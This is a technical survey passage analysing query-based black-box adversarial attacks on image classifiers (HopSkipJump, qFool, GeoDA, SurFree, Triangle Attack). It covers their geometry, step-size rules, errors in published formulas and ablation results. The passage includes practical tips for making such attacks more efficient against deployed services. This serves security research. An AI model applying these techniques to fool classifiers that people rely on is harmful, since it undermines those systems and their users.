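η > 2rc/(r² − c²)

if r is larger than c. If c is at least as large as r, no step along a flat boundary is too long. This is the case in round 1 of the example, where the estimate has five times the cosine of the perturbation. It explains why the attack can afford such a large first step.

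In later rounds, the perturbation is better aligned with the boundary's normal than any new estimate is. After round 16 in the table, r is 0.13 and the next estimate has a cosine of 0.042, so a step reduces the perturbation only if it is shorter than about 0.7 times the current distance. A step as long as the full distance would increase the perturbation from 1.22 to 1.31. The loop would still accept that step at the first attempt, because the resulting image would be adversarial.

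Neither the published algorithm nor MindSpore's port compares the new distance with the old one. Both continue from the new point and return the final image, even if an earlier one was closer. An attacker can store the closest image found so far and return that instead, without extra queries.

### Which step length works best?

The rule ξ = D/√t avoids the problem in the example because its step in round 17 is 0.24 times the distance. Chen and colleagues took the rule from their convergence theorem, which assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient. The theorem covers steps of D/t^q with q strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, so the rule, with q = 1/2, is just outside its range.

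They also tested the rule with the L2 attack, on the same CIFAR-10 network as the probing radius. They compared seven ways to choose the first step length, always followed by halving until the image was adversarial:

- the distance divided by √t (square-root decay)
- the distance divided by t (linear decay)
- the full distance in every round (no decay)
- a grid search, which tries many step lengths, returns each to the boundary, and keeps the closest result
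- constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0

Square-root decay gave the smallest median distances over the course of the attack. Linear decay and no decay were slightly slower. Grid search fell behind at first because of its extra queries, but eventually converged at a comparable rate. Constant steps did worse. The paper shows these results only as curves, and only for one network.

The flat-boundary formula gives a reason for this order. The best step is c/r times the distance. In round t, c² is proportional to √t, and r², which reflects all earlier probes, is proportional to about (2/3)t^(3/2), so the best η is close to √(1.5/t), or 1.2/√t. The next table compares the decay rules on the running example with HopSkipJump's batch sizes.

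| Step length | L2 distance after 5 rounds | After 16 rounds | After 42 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance/√t | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| Distance/t | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Full distance | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Best possible on a flat boundary | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.59 |

With no decay, each new estimate has as much weight as all the earlier ones combined, so the perturbation's cosine can't exceed about 2.4 times that of a single estimate. With linear decay, later estimates have too little weight. The decay rules differ little over the first few rounds, so an attacker with only 1,000 queries gains little from tuning them.

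Constant steps fail because the distance shrinks so much during an attack. On this CIFAR-10 network, the median distance is about 0.2 after 5,000 queries. A step of 1.0 is then five times the distance and undoes nearly all the earlier progress, while a step of 0.01 has almost no effect at the start.

Grid search could at most recover the small gap between the first and last rows of the table, and it takes many more queries than the halving rule. MindSpore's port tries 20 step lengths between 0.0001 and 1 times the distance and runs a binary search from every one that is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, where a binary search takes 18 queries, grid search uses up to 380 queries per round, while the halving rule uses about 19 and the first batch of probes has only 100.

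### The L-infinity version

The L-infinity attack estimates the normal in the same way but uses only the signs of the estimate. It adds ξ to every value where the estimate is positive and subtracts ξ where it is negative. The step length ξ again starts at D/√t, but D is now the largest change to any value.

To return to the boundary, the attack clips the image to a box around the original, in which no value differs from its original by more than c. If xᵢ is the original value and yᵢ the value after the step, the clipped value is

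max{min{yᵢ, xᵢ + c}, xᵢ − c}

The binary search for the smallest adversarial c takes 35 queries, so with a budget of 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the attack completes about one round fewer than the L2 version.

The clipping formula printed in Chen and colleagues' paper has the original and perturbed values swapped in two places. In the notation used here, it reads max{min{xᵢ, xᵢ + c}, yᵢ − c}. The inner minimum is always xᵢ, so the result can never fall below the original value. If the original value is 0.5, the perturbed value is 0.3 and c = 0.1, the result should be 0.4, but the printed formula gives 0.5, which removes the change. MindSpore's port correctly clips to the range from xᵢ − c to xᵢ + c.

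In the first round, ξ equals the largest existing change, so the step overrides every earlier change whose sign differs from the estimate's. After clipping, the perturbation is close to c times the signs of the estimate. Taking signs reduces the cosine with the normal by about 20%, because a small entry of the estimate counts as much as a large one. In the running example, the boundary in the direction of these signs is about 0.025 away in L-infinity distance, or 6 pixel levels.

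Later steps are smaller than the existing perturbation. In round 16, a step moves each input value by only a quarter of the current limit, so a change already at the limit keeps its sign even if the new estimate has the opposite sign. Reversing it takes several such estimates. The L-infinity attack therefore also combines information from many rounds.

Chen and colleagues show that, with the exact gradient in place of the estimate, HopSkipJump's L-infinity update has the same form as the Basic Iterative Method, a white-box attack that repeatedly takes a signed gradient step and clips the result to a box. The Basic Iterative Method fixes the size of the box in advance, but HopSkipJump has to choose it again in each round because its gradient estimate only works at the boundary.

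### Why targeted attacks are slower

The targeted attack runs the same loop with a different test for whether an image is adversarial, but it needs many more queries. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found that the untargeted attack produces good adversarial examples with about 1,000 queries, while the targeted attack needs 10,000 to 20,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the untargeted attack kept the average change within 4 pixel levels for 70% to 90% of images after 1,000 queries. The targeted attack needed 2,000 to 5,000 queries for the same result.

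The targeted attack usually starts from an image far from the original, but if the boundary were flat, the extra distance would hardly matter. If the first boundary point in the running example were 90 away instead of 40, the distance after one round would be 10.1 instead of 9.2.

Distance doesn't explain the gap either, although the boundary of a chosen class is further away than the nearest boundary of any class. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with full access to the model, reaches a targeted L2 distance of 0.96 on ImageNet. If the boundary were a hyperplane at that distance and HopSkipJump started 90 away, five rounds would bring the distance down to about 16.5. The measured median after 1,000 queries is 72. The shape of the target region is therefore a likelier cause.

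A linear classifier shows why the shape of a class's region could matter. It scores each class with a linear function of the pixel values and picks the highest, so each class's region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An untargeted attack moves out of the original class's region, and a straight line that has left a convex region can't re-enter it, so an outward step of any length is adversarial. A targeted attack moves into the target class's region, and a straight line can leave that region on the far side, so the attack may have to halve its steps many times. Deep networks are not linear, but the target region still borders on hundreds of other classes, and a long step in a poorly estimated direction can end in any of them.

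Chen and colleagues suspect a poor local minimum as a further cause. This could not arise with a linear classifier, because its target region is convex and has only one point closest to the original. It requires a target region with a more complicated shape, such as one with several bulges towards the original. The attack may then settle on the first bulge it reaches, so its result depends on the starting image.

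Chen and colleagues started each attack from one randomly chosen image and left better choices to future work. A simple option is to run a short binary search from several images of the target class and start from the boundary point closest to the original image. Ten images with ten queries each would take 100 queries, as many as the first batch of probes. The closest starting point doesn't necessarily lead to the closest final image, though, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the result varies between starting images.

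## What do qFool and GeoDA gain by treating the boundary as flat?

A flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so one good estimate of the normal, made at any boundary point, gives the direction from the original image to the closest point on the boundary. qFool and GeoDA both rely on this shortcut, whereas HopSkipJump keeps the perturbation it has already built up and adds each new estimate of the normal to it.

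### qFool's three steps

Liu and colleagues build their untargeted attack from three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the original image x until the label changes, then use binary search along the noise to find a boundary point.
2. Submit a batch of probes around the boundary point and compute the estimated normal.
3. Go back to x and search along the estimated normal until the label changes.

The crossing found in step 3 becomes the boundary point for the next round. qFool uses the old boundary point only as the place to measure the normal, whereas HopSkipJump also starts its step from there.

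In the running example, where a flat boundary lies 0.16 from the original image, a first round of 100 probes shrinks the distance from 40 to 7.8, and a second round of 9,900 probes shrinks it to 0.80. A single batch of 10,000 probes at the first boundary point would have reached 0.79, so the first round doesn't help on a flat boundary.

Working in rounds helps when the boundary is flat only in places. Liu and colleagues rely on earlier work that found low curvature close to adversarial examples, and a point 40 away isn't close. A first round with few queries moves the measurement nearer to the original, where the normal should be more like the one the attacker needs. With 10,000 queries on each of 250 ImageNet images, qFool never took more than four rounds. More than 30% of the images took only two, and the last round usually used most of the queries. The attack sets the number of queries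 in each round as it runs, adding more for as long as the perturbation keeps shrinking fast enough.

Liu and colleagues also tried qFool on Google's image-recognition service, which returns several tags with confidence scores, but they used only the top tag. In one example, qFool changed that tag from "dog like mammal" to "hair" in 1,500 queries, altering pixels by about 2.2 levels on average. In another, it changed "flag" to "sky" in 500 queries, altering pixels by 0.4 levels on average. Both images were hand-picked, and the paper gives no success rate for the service. The new tags may also describe something that is in the picture, in which case the failure is milder than a false tag.

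### Why the targeted attack can't use the shortcut

For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues drop step 3. They start from an image of the target class, which may be far from x, so they no longer treat the boundary between the two as flat.

Noise in the estimate is also a problem. After 100 probes, the estimated normal is 88.8 degrees off, so searching from x along it is close to searching in a random direction. That is good enough for an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. But a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, and Liu and colleagues point out that random noise almost never turns an image into a chosen class.

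The targeted version of qFool therefore walks along the boundary. It finds the first boundary point on the segment between x and the target image, estimates the normal there, and moves a small distance δ along the estimate into the target region. It then searches the segment from x to this new point for the next boundary point. It stops when the perturbation is parallel to the normal. Each round is nearly the same as HopSkipJump's, but takes a short step instead of one that starts at D/√t. Most of the perturbation still comes from the target image, which keeps the search near the target region.

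The choice of target image affects the final error. Liu and colleagues attacked one picture of a school bus with nine different target images, three from each of three classes, using about 100,000 queries each time. The final mean squared error ranged from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 1.7 in L2 distance. The distance to the target image didn't predict this error, and the closest and farthest targets gave almost identical values, 3.09 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.08 × 10⁻⁴.

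At smaller budgets, starting closer seems to help. In *CGBA*, a later paper that shares an author with GeoDA, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) tried up to 50 images of the target class before starting. For each candidate, they tested the point in its direction at the best distance found so far and ran a binary search only if that point was adversarial, so most candidates needed one query. This took roughly 110 queries and reduced the starting distance by more than 30, from around 85. Their two attacks then converged faster, even counting the extra queries.

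### GeoDA: the smallest perturbation that reaches a hyperplane

GeoDA, which is also untargeted, turns the same geometry into an optimisation problem, so the attacker can choose how to measure the perturbation. Rahmati and colleagues replace the boundary with a hyperplane that passes through a known boundary point and has the estimated normal, then look for the smallest perturbation v that puts x + v on the hyperplane.

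"Smallest" is measured by an Lp norm, (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, at p = 2 it is the L2 distance, and as p grows it approaches the L-infinity distance.

Let n be the unit normal and r the L2 distance from x to the hyperplane (r was a cosine in the last section). A perturbation reaches the hyperplane if n·v = r. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the rule that a dot product is at most the product of two lengths, then gives

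r = n·v ≤ ‖n‖_q × ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

No perturbation that reaches the hyperplane can therefore have an Lp norm below r/‖n‖_q. The two sides are equal if every vᵢ has the same sign as nᵢ and |vᵢ|^p is proportional to |nᵢ|^q. Since q/p = 1/(p − 1), the best perturbation is

vᵢ = t × sign(nᵢ) × |nᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

where t is the scale at which v just reaches the hyperplane.

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and v points along the normal. As p goes to infinity the exponent falls to 0, so every value changes by the same amount and the normal determines only the sign of each change. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates in the value where the normal has its largest entry.

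The table gives the three cases for the running example, assuming that the entries of the normal are spread like normally distributed random numbers.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Size | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Only the value with the largest entry in n | r divided by the largest entry | about 14 |
| L2 | Along n | r | 0.16 |
| L-infinity | Along the signs of n | r divided by the sum of all entries, ignoring signs | 0.0005, or 0.13 pixel levels |

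An attacker has only an estimate of the boundary's normal n, so the real perturbations are larger. With 1,000 probes, for example, a perturbation that follows the signs of the estimate reaches the boundary when each pixel changes by about 2 levels.

The general solution in the GeoDA paper (equation 13) is wrong because it leaves out the factor |nᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)) and only divides the signs of the estimated normal by ‖n‖_q. This changes every value by the same amount whatever p is, so at p = 2 the formula gives the sign vector instead of the normal. The paper's L2 update uses the normal, so the mistake seems to be in the formula, not the method. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey reprints the sign-only version next to an L2 step along the normal.

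The mistake matters to anyone implementing the attack from the paper. Searching along the signs in an L2 attack makes the perturbation about 25% longer. The printed algorithm is worse, because it finds the multiple of the sign vector that reaches the boundary and then moves the image by the same multiple of the normal. At p = 2 the sign vector has length 388 and the normal has length 1, so the image would move only about 1/310 of the way to the boundary.

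### Changing as few values as possible

The L1 solution can't work unmodified, because it would change one value by about 14 when pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Rahmati and colleagues therefore add these limits to the problem and spread the change over several values. Their sparse attack first runs the L2 version to get a boundary point and an estimated normal. It then ranks the input values by the absolute value of their entries in the estimate and sets the top k to 1 where the entry is positive and 0 where it is negative.

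The attack finds the smallest sufficient k by binary search. This works because every extra value moves the image further towards the estimated hyperplane, so if k values are enough, any larger number is too. The search starts with a range from 0 to d, and 18 halvings are enough for d = 150,528. It uses no queries because it only checks whether the image has crossed the *estimated* hyperplane, so the final image may not fool the classifier.

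Assuming a flat boundary gives a rough estimate of how often the sparse image would fail to cross it. Suppose the estimated normal has cosine c with the true normal, and the L2 search along the estimate reached the boundary at distance r/c. The sparse changes must then cover r/c along the estimate, which on average moves the image c times as far, or r, along the true normal. The sparse image therefore lands on the true boundary on average, and chance decides which side it falls on.

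Rahmati and colleagues replace the boundary point z with z + ζ(z − x), where ζ is zero or larger, to move the hyperplane further from x. They found that this margin improved the results. A larger ζ fools the classifier more often but changes more values.

They tested the attack on ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images:

| Attack | Queries | Images that fooled the classifier | Median share of values changed |
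|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.4% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.3% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.2% | 2.36% |
| SparseFool (white-box) | – | 100% | 0.23% |

At 2,000 queries, GeoDA changes about 4,600 of the 150,528 values, compared with about 350 for SparseFool, which has full access to the model. With more queries, the L2 attack finds a boundary point closer to the original, which makes the perturbation sparser. But a budget twenty times as large raises the success rate by less than three percentage points. An attacker could probably fix many of the failures by submitting the final image and raising k until the label changes, which would take only a few queries.

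Sparse perturbations are also easy to see because each changed value goes all the way to 0 or 1. Rahmati and colleagues had to magnify the L2 and L-infinity perturbations to show them in print, but not the sparse ones.

### What restarting from the original image costs

In both attacks, the search in each round starts at x. If the estimated normal has a cosine c with the true one, a search towards a flat boundary at distance r ends at

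r/c = r√(1 + πd/(2N))

where N is the number of probes in the latest round. The distance of the previous boundary point doesn't appear in this formula, and neither do the earlier batches. If 1,000 probes follow a round of 10,000, the distance in the running example goes from 0.79 back up to 2.5.

HopSkipJump has an advantage on a flat boundary because it averages over all its rounds. GeoDA's batches grow by a factor of about 1.4 per round, so the last batch gets only about 30% of the probes. The table compares the two attacks on the running example and also gives the distance for a single batch that uses the whole budget. The GeoDA and single-batch columns exclude boundary-search queries.

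| Query budget | Single batch | GeoDA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.61 |

This ranking doesn't hold on real networks. In Rahmati and colleagues' experiments, GeoDA had a smaller median L2 distance than HopSkipJump at all three budgets, even without a low-frequency subspace. When Reza and colleagues reran both attacks on ResNet-50, GeoDA did better at 1,000 queries and worse at 20,000. They ran GeoDA in a low-frequency subspace and HopSkipJump in the full space, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarting.

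On a curved boundary, restarting has advantages that the table leaves out. HopSkipJump's perturbation still contains estimates from boundary points far from the original, where the normal may have been different, whereas GeoDA replaces its estimate in every round. GeoDA also has no step length to choose, so it can't step too far. However, Reza and colleagues point out that a line from x along the estimated normal can miss a narrow adversarial region completely, so GeoDA's search may never reach the adversarial side.

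### Reusing earlier estimates

An attacker can restart from the original image and still use the earlier batches. Rahmati and colleagues suggest tilting the new probes towards the previous estimate, and also taking a weighted average of the new and old estimates, with more weight on recent ones. They don't report how much either helps.

On a flat boundary, a weighted average of the old and new estimates of the normal is better than either alone. Suppose the old estimate has a cosine of 0.05 with the normal, and a new batch of 1,000 probes gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.065. The squared cosines add, as they do in HopSkipJump, so the best weighted average has a cosine of 0.082. In the running example, that shortens the distance from 2.5 to 1.95. With the right weights in every round, GeoDA would come close to the results in the single-batch column of the table.

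Tilting the probes barely helps here. With β = 0.5 in Rahmati and colleagues' covariance formula, the tilt favours only one direction out of 150,528, so almost all of the variance still goes into random directions and the cosine stays at 0.065. The tilt matters only if β is very small, around the square of the old estimate's cosine, or if the old direction is much more accurate, as a direction taken from a substitute network may well be.

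The best weights depend on the cosines, which the attacker doesn't know, so CGBA finds the mix by experiment. In the plane that contains the current perturbation and the new estimate, it draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from x to the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, it meets this plane in a line. Because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, the line crosses the semicircle at the line's closest point to x. A binary search along the semicircle finds this point, which gives the best mix of the two directions.

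*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) traces this construction, which SurFree also uses, to GeoDA's hyperplane approximation. qFool used local flatness a year before GeoDA but did not state the hyperplane problem.

Reza and colleagues compared the semicircular search with GeoDA's straight search on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the same first boundary point and the same estimates for both. The semicircular search gave clearly smaller perturbations at every batch size. Averaging can't explain most of this gain, because the first perturbation in the running example has a cosine of only 0.004, and combining it with an estimate from 100 probes would shorten the distance by about 2% on a flat boundary. The rest probably comes from curvature.

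### Fewer rounds, larger batches

An attack can send probes at the same time only if they are in the same batch, so when the model can process many images in parallel, the number of rounds largely determines how long the attack takes.

| Query budget | Rounds, Boundary Attack | Rounds, HopSkipJump | Rounds, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 17 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 42 | 14 |

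Rahmati and colleagues count about 1,200 sequential steps in HopSkipJump's 42 rounds at 20,000 queries, mostly in binary searches, and about 400 for GeoDA if its searches are equally precise. At 1,000 queries, they count the same number of rounds for both attacks, so GeoDA's advantage in waiting time appears only with larger budgets.

For qFool, Liu and colleagues report about 3 rounds at 10,000 queries, compared with about 500 for Boundary Attack. qFool is less parallel than the figure of 3 makes it look. Within a round, the printed algorithm adds probes in small groups and runs a new binary search from x after each group to check whether the perturbation is still shrinking. The attacker has to wait for each search to finish. The algorithm also counts only the probes towards its query limit, so the searches use additional queries.

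Rahmati and colleagues describe the benefit as larger batches on several graphics processors, which helps a researcher who runs the model locally. An attacker on a commercial service may gain nothing if the service limits the request rate. Google's service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take at least 11 minutes, however few rounds the attack needs.

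## Can an attack do without estimating the normal?

With a budget of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump finishes about five rounds, and most of the queries go to probes that only help estimate the normal. SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, uses no such probes. Once it has a first boundary point, it submits only images that are closer to the original than the current one, so any that are adversarial are improvements.

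### The plateaus in the distance curve

The distance to the original image stays level while HopSkipJump submits probes to estimate the normal, which takes 100 queries in the first round and 400 in the sixteenth. Maho and colleagues say that earlier papers didn't show these plateaus because they plotted the distance against the number of rounds instead of queries. The plateaus remained visible in an average over 350 ImageNet images because each attack sends its batches at the same query counts for every image.

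Maho and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump with a first batch of 10 probes instead of 100. Smaller batches gave poorer estimates and smaller improvements, but the improvements came more often, and the distance fell about as fast. They therefore removed the batch entirely and used the queries to try more directions.

Under the flat-boundary formula, batch size also matters little. The squared cosines of successive estimates add, so ten batches of 10 probes are about as useful as one batch of 100. With ideal step lengths and 1,000 queries, a first batch of 10 brings the running example to a distance of 3.5, and a first batch of 100 brings it to 2.7. The smaller batches do slightly worse because each round also needs a 26-query binary search.

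The drop at the end of a plateau can therefore make up for the queries used during it, unless the attacker's budget runs out in the middle of a batch. Whether SurFree is more efficient depends on how much the distortion falls with each direction it tries.

### The geometry of a random plane

Let z be a boundary point at distance D from the original image x, and let u be the unit vector from x towards z. SurFree draws a random unit vector v perpendicular to u and searches only the plane through x that contains both. A point in this plane has the form

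x + D(1 − s)(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where θ is the angle from the current perturbation and s is the fraction by which the distance shrinks.

If the boundary is flat, it crosses the plane in a straight line through z. Let ψ be the angle between u and the perpendicular to this line. The perpendicular is then cos ψ · u + sin ψ · v, and the point is adversarial if it lies on the far side of the line:

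(1 − s)(cos θ cos ψ + sin θ sin ψ) ≥ cos ψ

Dividing by cos ψ and rearranging gives, for a positive θ,

tan ψ ≥ (1 − (1 − s) cos θ) / ((1 − s) sin θ)

For a negative θ, the same condition holds with the signs of both angles reversed. The attacker chooses everything on the right side but doesn't know ψ. For a given shrinkage s, the best θ minimizes the right side, so that the point is adversarial for the widest range of ψ. Setting the derivative to zero gives cos θ = 1 − s, and the right side becomes tan θ.

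To shrink the distance by 13.4%, for example, the best angle is θ = 30°, where the attempt succeeds if ψ is at least 30°. The attempt needs a ψ of at least 44° at θ = 10° and at least 37° at θ = 60°.

With this pairing, the candidate images lie at

x + D cos θ (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

Measured from the midpoint between x and z, each candidate is at (D/2)(cos 2θ · u + sin 2θ · v). The candidates therefore lie on a circle whose diameter joins the original image to the boundary point. CGBA later used the same circle, but in a plane that contains an estimated normal.

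A candidate is adversarial exactly when θ has the same sign as ψ and is no larger in magnitude, so the attacker can binary search along the circle for the largest angle that works. The search ends at θ = ψ, the closest point to x on the line. The distance falls from D to D cos ψ, a relative cut of 1 − cos ψ, or 13.4% at ψ = 30°. If ψ is zero, the current point is already the closest one in the plane, and the attacker has to try another direction.

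### One iteration of SurFree

On ImageNet, SurFree draws its directions from low-frequency patterns. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. SurFree gives each selected pattern a random weight of −1, 0 or 1, scales the weights according to the original image, and converts the result back into pixels. It then performs these steps:

1. Make the new direction perpendicular to the current perturbation and to the last 100 directions, and scale it to unit length.
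2. Submit the points on the circle at +30°, −30°, +20°, −20°, +10° and −10°, stopping at the first adversarial image.
3. If all six fail, give up the direction, reduce all the test angles by 2%, and draw another.
4. If one succeeds, use binary search between that angle and the next larger one, 10° further on.
5. Take the result as the new boundary point and enlarge the test angles by about 2%.

The attack tests the largest angles first in the hope of a big improvement, and it must test both signs because the attacker doesn't know which side of the current perturbation the normal lies on. The binary search takes at most ten queries and stops early once its range is below 1% of the current distance. If that range is measured along the circle, an interval of 10° takes five queries.

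The printed algorithm has a small error. The test after the loop uses "less than" where it needs "at most", so it treats a success at the last of the six angles as a failure. A literal implementation therefore discards some usable directions.

Step 1 avoids searching the same directions twice. On a flat boundary, searching a direction again after a completed search gains nothing. At d = 150,528, though, a random direction overlaps so little with 100 earlier ones that the expected saving is under 0.1%. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixel values, the saving with 100 earlier directions is about 13%.

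### What a random direction is worth

The numbers in this subsection come from applying Maho and colleagues' geometry to the running example of a flat boundary 0.16 away from the original image. Maho and colleagues did not calculate these numbers themselves.

In the random plane, tan ψ is the normal's component along v divided by its component along u. The component along v is typically 1/√d, or 0.0026. The component along u is the cosine between the perturbation and the normal. It equals 0.16/D, so it grows as the attack gets closer.

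| Distance from the original | Typical angle ψ | Cut from one direction | Directions needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33° | 16% | 7 |
| 10 | 9° | 1.3% | 120 |
| 1 | 0.9° | 0.01% | 11,600 |

Random directions thus work very well at a distance of 40 and hardly at all at 1. An attack that is already close to the boundary's nearest point has little left to gain from them.

The test angles have to shrink along with ψ. At a distance of 40, about 78% of directions allow an angle of at least 10°, the smallest that SurFree tests at first, but at a distance of 5 only 3% do. Reducing the smallest test angle from 10° to 0.9° takes about 120 failed directions, or 700 queries.

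The last column of the table follows from a simple rule. Each completed search adds the square of the normal's component along v to the squared cosine of the perturbation. On average, that is 1/d. One of HopSkipJump's probes adds about 2/(πd), so a random direction is worth about 1.6 probes. But it costs SurFree six queries to reject a direction and up to eleven to use one. If we take eight as the average and assume that every direction delivers its full gain, the two attacks compare as follows:

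| Queries, including the first binary search | Distance, SurFree | Distance, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 40 |
| 150 | 15 | 9.2 |
| 320 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

SurFree is ahead of HopSkipJump only until HopSkipJump finishes its first round. On a flat boundary, estimating the normal uses queries more efficiently, even counting the plateaus where HopSkipJump spends queries on the estimate without reducing the distortion.

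Experiments on real networks contradict this ranking. Maho and colleagues found SurFree ahead of HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA (Li and colleagues) for the first few thousand queries on ImageNet. Its choice of frequency patterns explains part of the lead. When SurFree drew its directions from a DCT of the whole image, as GeoDA and QEBA do, it led for only about 800 queries. But it also led for about 5,000 queries on MNIST, where it searched the pixel values directly, without restricting itself to a subspace.

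Curvature plausibly explains the rest of the lead. Short probes measure the normal near a boundary point, and that normal may be a poor guide over a long step. At an angle of 30°, SurFree tests a candidate whose distance from the boundary point is half the current distance to the original input, and the candidate's label shows whether this large move works.

Maho and colleagues leave the theoretical question open and conclude that it needs further investigation. They cite a result that, for a smooth convex boundary, random coordinate descent, which improves one direction at a time, converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent in the worst case. An attacker must also spend queries to estimate the gradient.

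Each SurFree query depends on the previous answer, which slows the attack. With 1,000 queries per image on ResNet-18, it took 7.8 seconds, compared with 4.1 for HopSkipJump. GeoDA and QEBA, which batch their probes, took 9.6 and 9.8 seconds, so batching doesn't guarantee a faster attack.

### Which parts of SurFree matter?

Maho and colleagues compared four versions of SurFree on 100 MNIST digits. The version that skipped the binary search after the sign test kept up with the full attack only at the beginning, because it missed part of the reduction in distortion that each direction offered.

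Another version added an interpolation step for curved boundaries. After the binary search finds an angle θ*, the attacker finds the boundary at half that angle, on the line from x through the circle. The attacker now knows the boundary's distance at three angles: D at zero, δ at θ*/2, and D cos θ* at θ*. Let a = D − δ be the shrinkage at the half angle and b = D − D cos θ* the shrinkage at the full angle. A parabola through the three distances is lowest at

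θ̂ = (θ*/4) × (4a − b) / (2a − b)

The attacker runs one more binary search to find the boundary in that direction, then keeps the closest of the points found. On a flat boundary, θ̂ is almost the same as θ*, so the step gains nothing. In the experiment, the step sometimes helped a lot, but its two extra binary searches slowed the attack on average. It also made the results vary more when Maho and colleagues attacked one digit 20 times.

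The plain version, with binary search and no interpolation, gave the best balance. Maho and colleagues take this as evidence that the flat-boundary assumption is good enough for rapid progress, at least on a small network and 28 × 28 images. Changing the 2% adjustment of the test angles had little effect, as long as it wasn't zero. Testing more than three angle sizes didn't help, since the binary search refines the angle.

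The choice of random directions mattered far more. The next table gives the mean L2 distance on ResNet-18 for several ways to draw them. SurFree used low-frequency patterns from 8 × 8 pixel blocks in every row except the first. "Shaping" scales each random weight according to the strength of the same pattern in the original image.

| Source of directions | Shaping | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
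|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | None | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Lowest 50% of frequencies | None | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| Lowest 50% of frequencies | Proportional | 20.1 | 12.0 |
| Lowest 50% of frequencies | tanh | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| Lowest 25% of frequencies | None | 18.3 | 9.9 |

The idea of shaping comes from watermarking, where a mark is harder to see if it resembles the texture of the picture. Proportional shaping put too much of the change into a few strong patterns, especially in images with sharp edges. The tanh function avoids this because it levels off for large values. Maho and colleagues chose tanh with the lowest 50% of frequencies because it did best after 100 queries, although unshaped directions from the lowest 25% were slightly better after 1,000.

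Drawing directions from pixel values left the mean distance at 17.2, much worse than the 5.6 calculated for a flat boundary. A few difficult images strongly affect the mean, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that random directions help less on a real network than in theory.

### Triangle Attack

SurFree returns to the boundary in every iteration. *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement too. Like SurFree, it picks a random plane through the original image and the current adversarial image, but it looks for the next image by constructing a triangle.

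The triangle's corners are the original image x, the current adversarial image and the candidate for the next one. Let β be the angle at x and α the angle at the candidate. The remaining angle, at the current image, is 180° − α − β. By the law of sines, each side of a triangle is proportional to the sine of the opposite angle, so

new distance / old distance = sin(α + β) / sin α

The candidate is closer to x than the current image if the angle at the current image is smaller than α, that is, if β + 2α > 180°.

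Expanding the ratio gives cos β + cot α · sin β. At α = 90° the second term disappears and the distance is multiplied by cos β, so SurFree's circle is the special case in which the triangle has a right angle at the candidate. With β = 30°, the distance falls by 13.4% at α = 90°, by 18.4% at α = 95.7°, and by 8.4% at α = 84.3°. A larger α brings the candidate closer to x but makes it less likely to be adversarial.

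Triangle Attack starts with α = 90° and adjusts it after every query. It raises α by 0.01 radians (0.57°) after a success and lowers it by one twentieth as much after a failure, because failures are much more common. It keeps α between 84.3° and 95.7°, the two angles in the example.

On a flat boundary, an attacker who starts from a boundary point can't do better than α = 90°, since the right-angled triangle already reaches the closest point in the plane. A larger α is useful because Triangle Attack's current image usually lies some way inside the adversarial side, which leaves room to move closer to x.

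For each plane, the attack tests a triangle with a small β, normally 11.25°, and then its mirror image. If both fail, it abandons the plane after two queries, whereas SurFree uses six queries. If either succeeds, it runs a binary search for a larger β, which takes two steps by default.

The short search is coarse. With α held at 90°, it tests 51° and then either 31° or 70°. In a plane that allows an angle of 15°, both tests fail and the attacker keeps the 11.25° triangle, which cuts the distance by 1.9% instead of the possible 3.4%. The attacker uses the saved queries to try more planes.

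### What Triangle Attack's ablations found

Wang and colleagues found that returning to the boundary by binary search after each successful triangle lowered the success rate within 1,000 queries. The rate fell steadily as they added search steps, most of all under the strictest limit on perturbation size. The extra precision did not make up for the queries it used, which could have gone to trying new planes.

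The attack depends heavily on how it chooses its random directions. It builds each one from only a few components in the lowest 10% of frequencies. The default "dimension" is three, which presumably means three frequency patterns. Raising the dimension towards ten made the attack worse. Including more high frequencies generally made it worse too.

Wang and colleagues compared four versions on ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries per image. They counted an attack as successful if the root-mean-square change per value was below a limit. For these images, limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to L2 distances of about 39, 19 and 3.9.

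| Version | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.05 | Success at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel space | 39.5% | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| Direction from frequency space, triangle in pixel space | 97.5% | 73.0% | 22.5% |
| All frequencies | 98.5% | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| Lowest 10% of frequencies | 100% | 94.0% | 51.5% |

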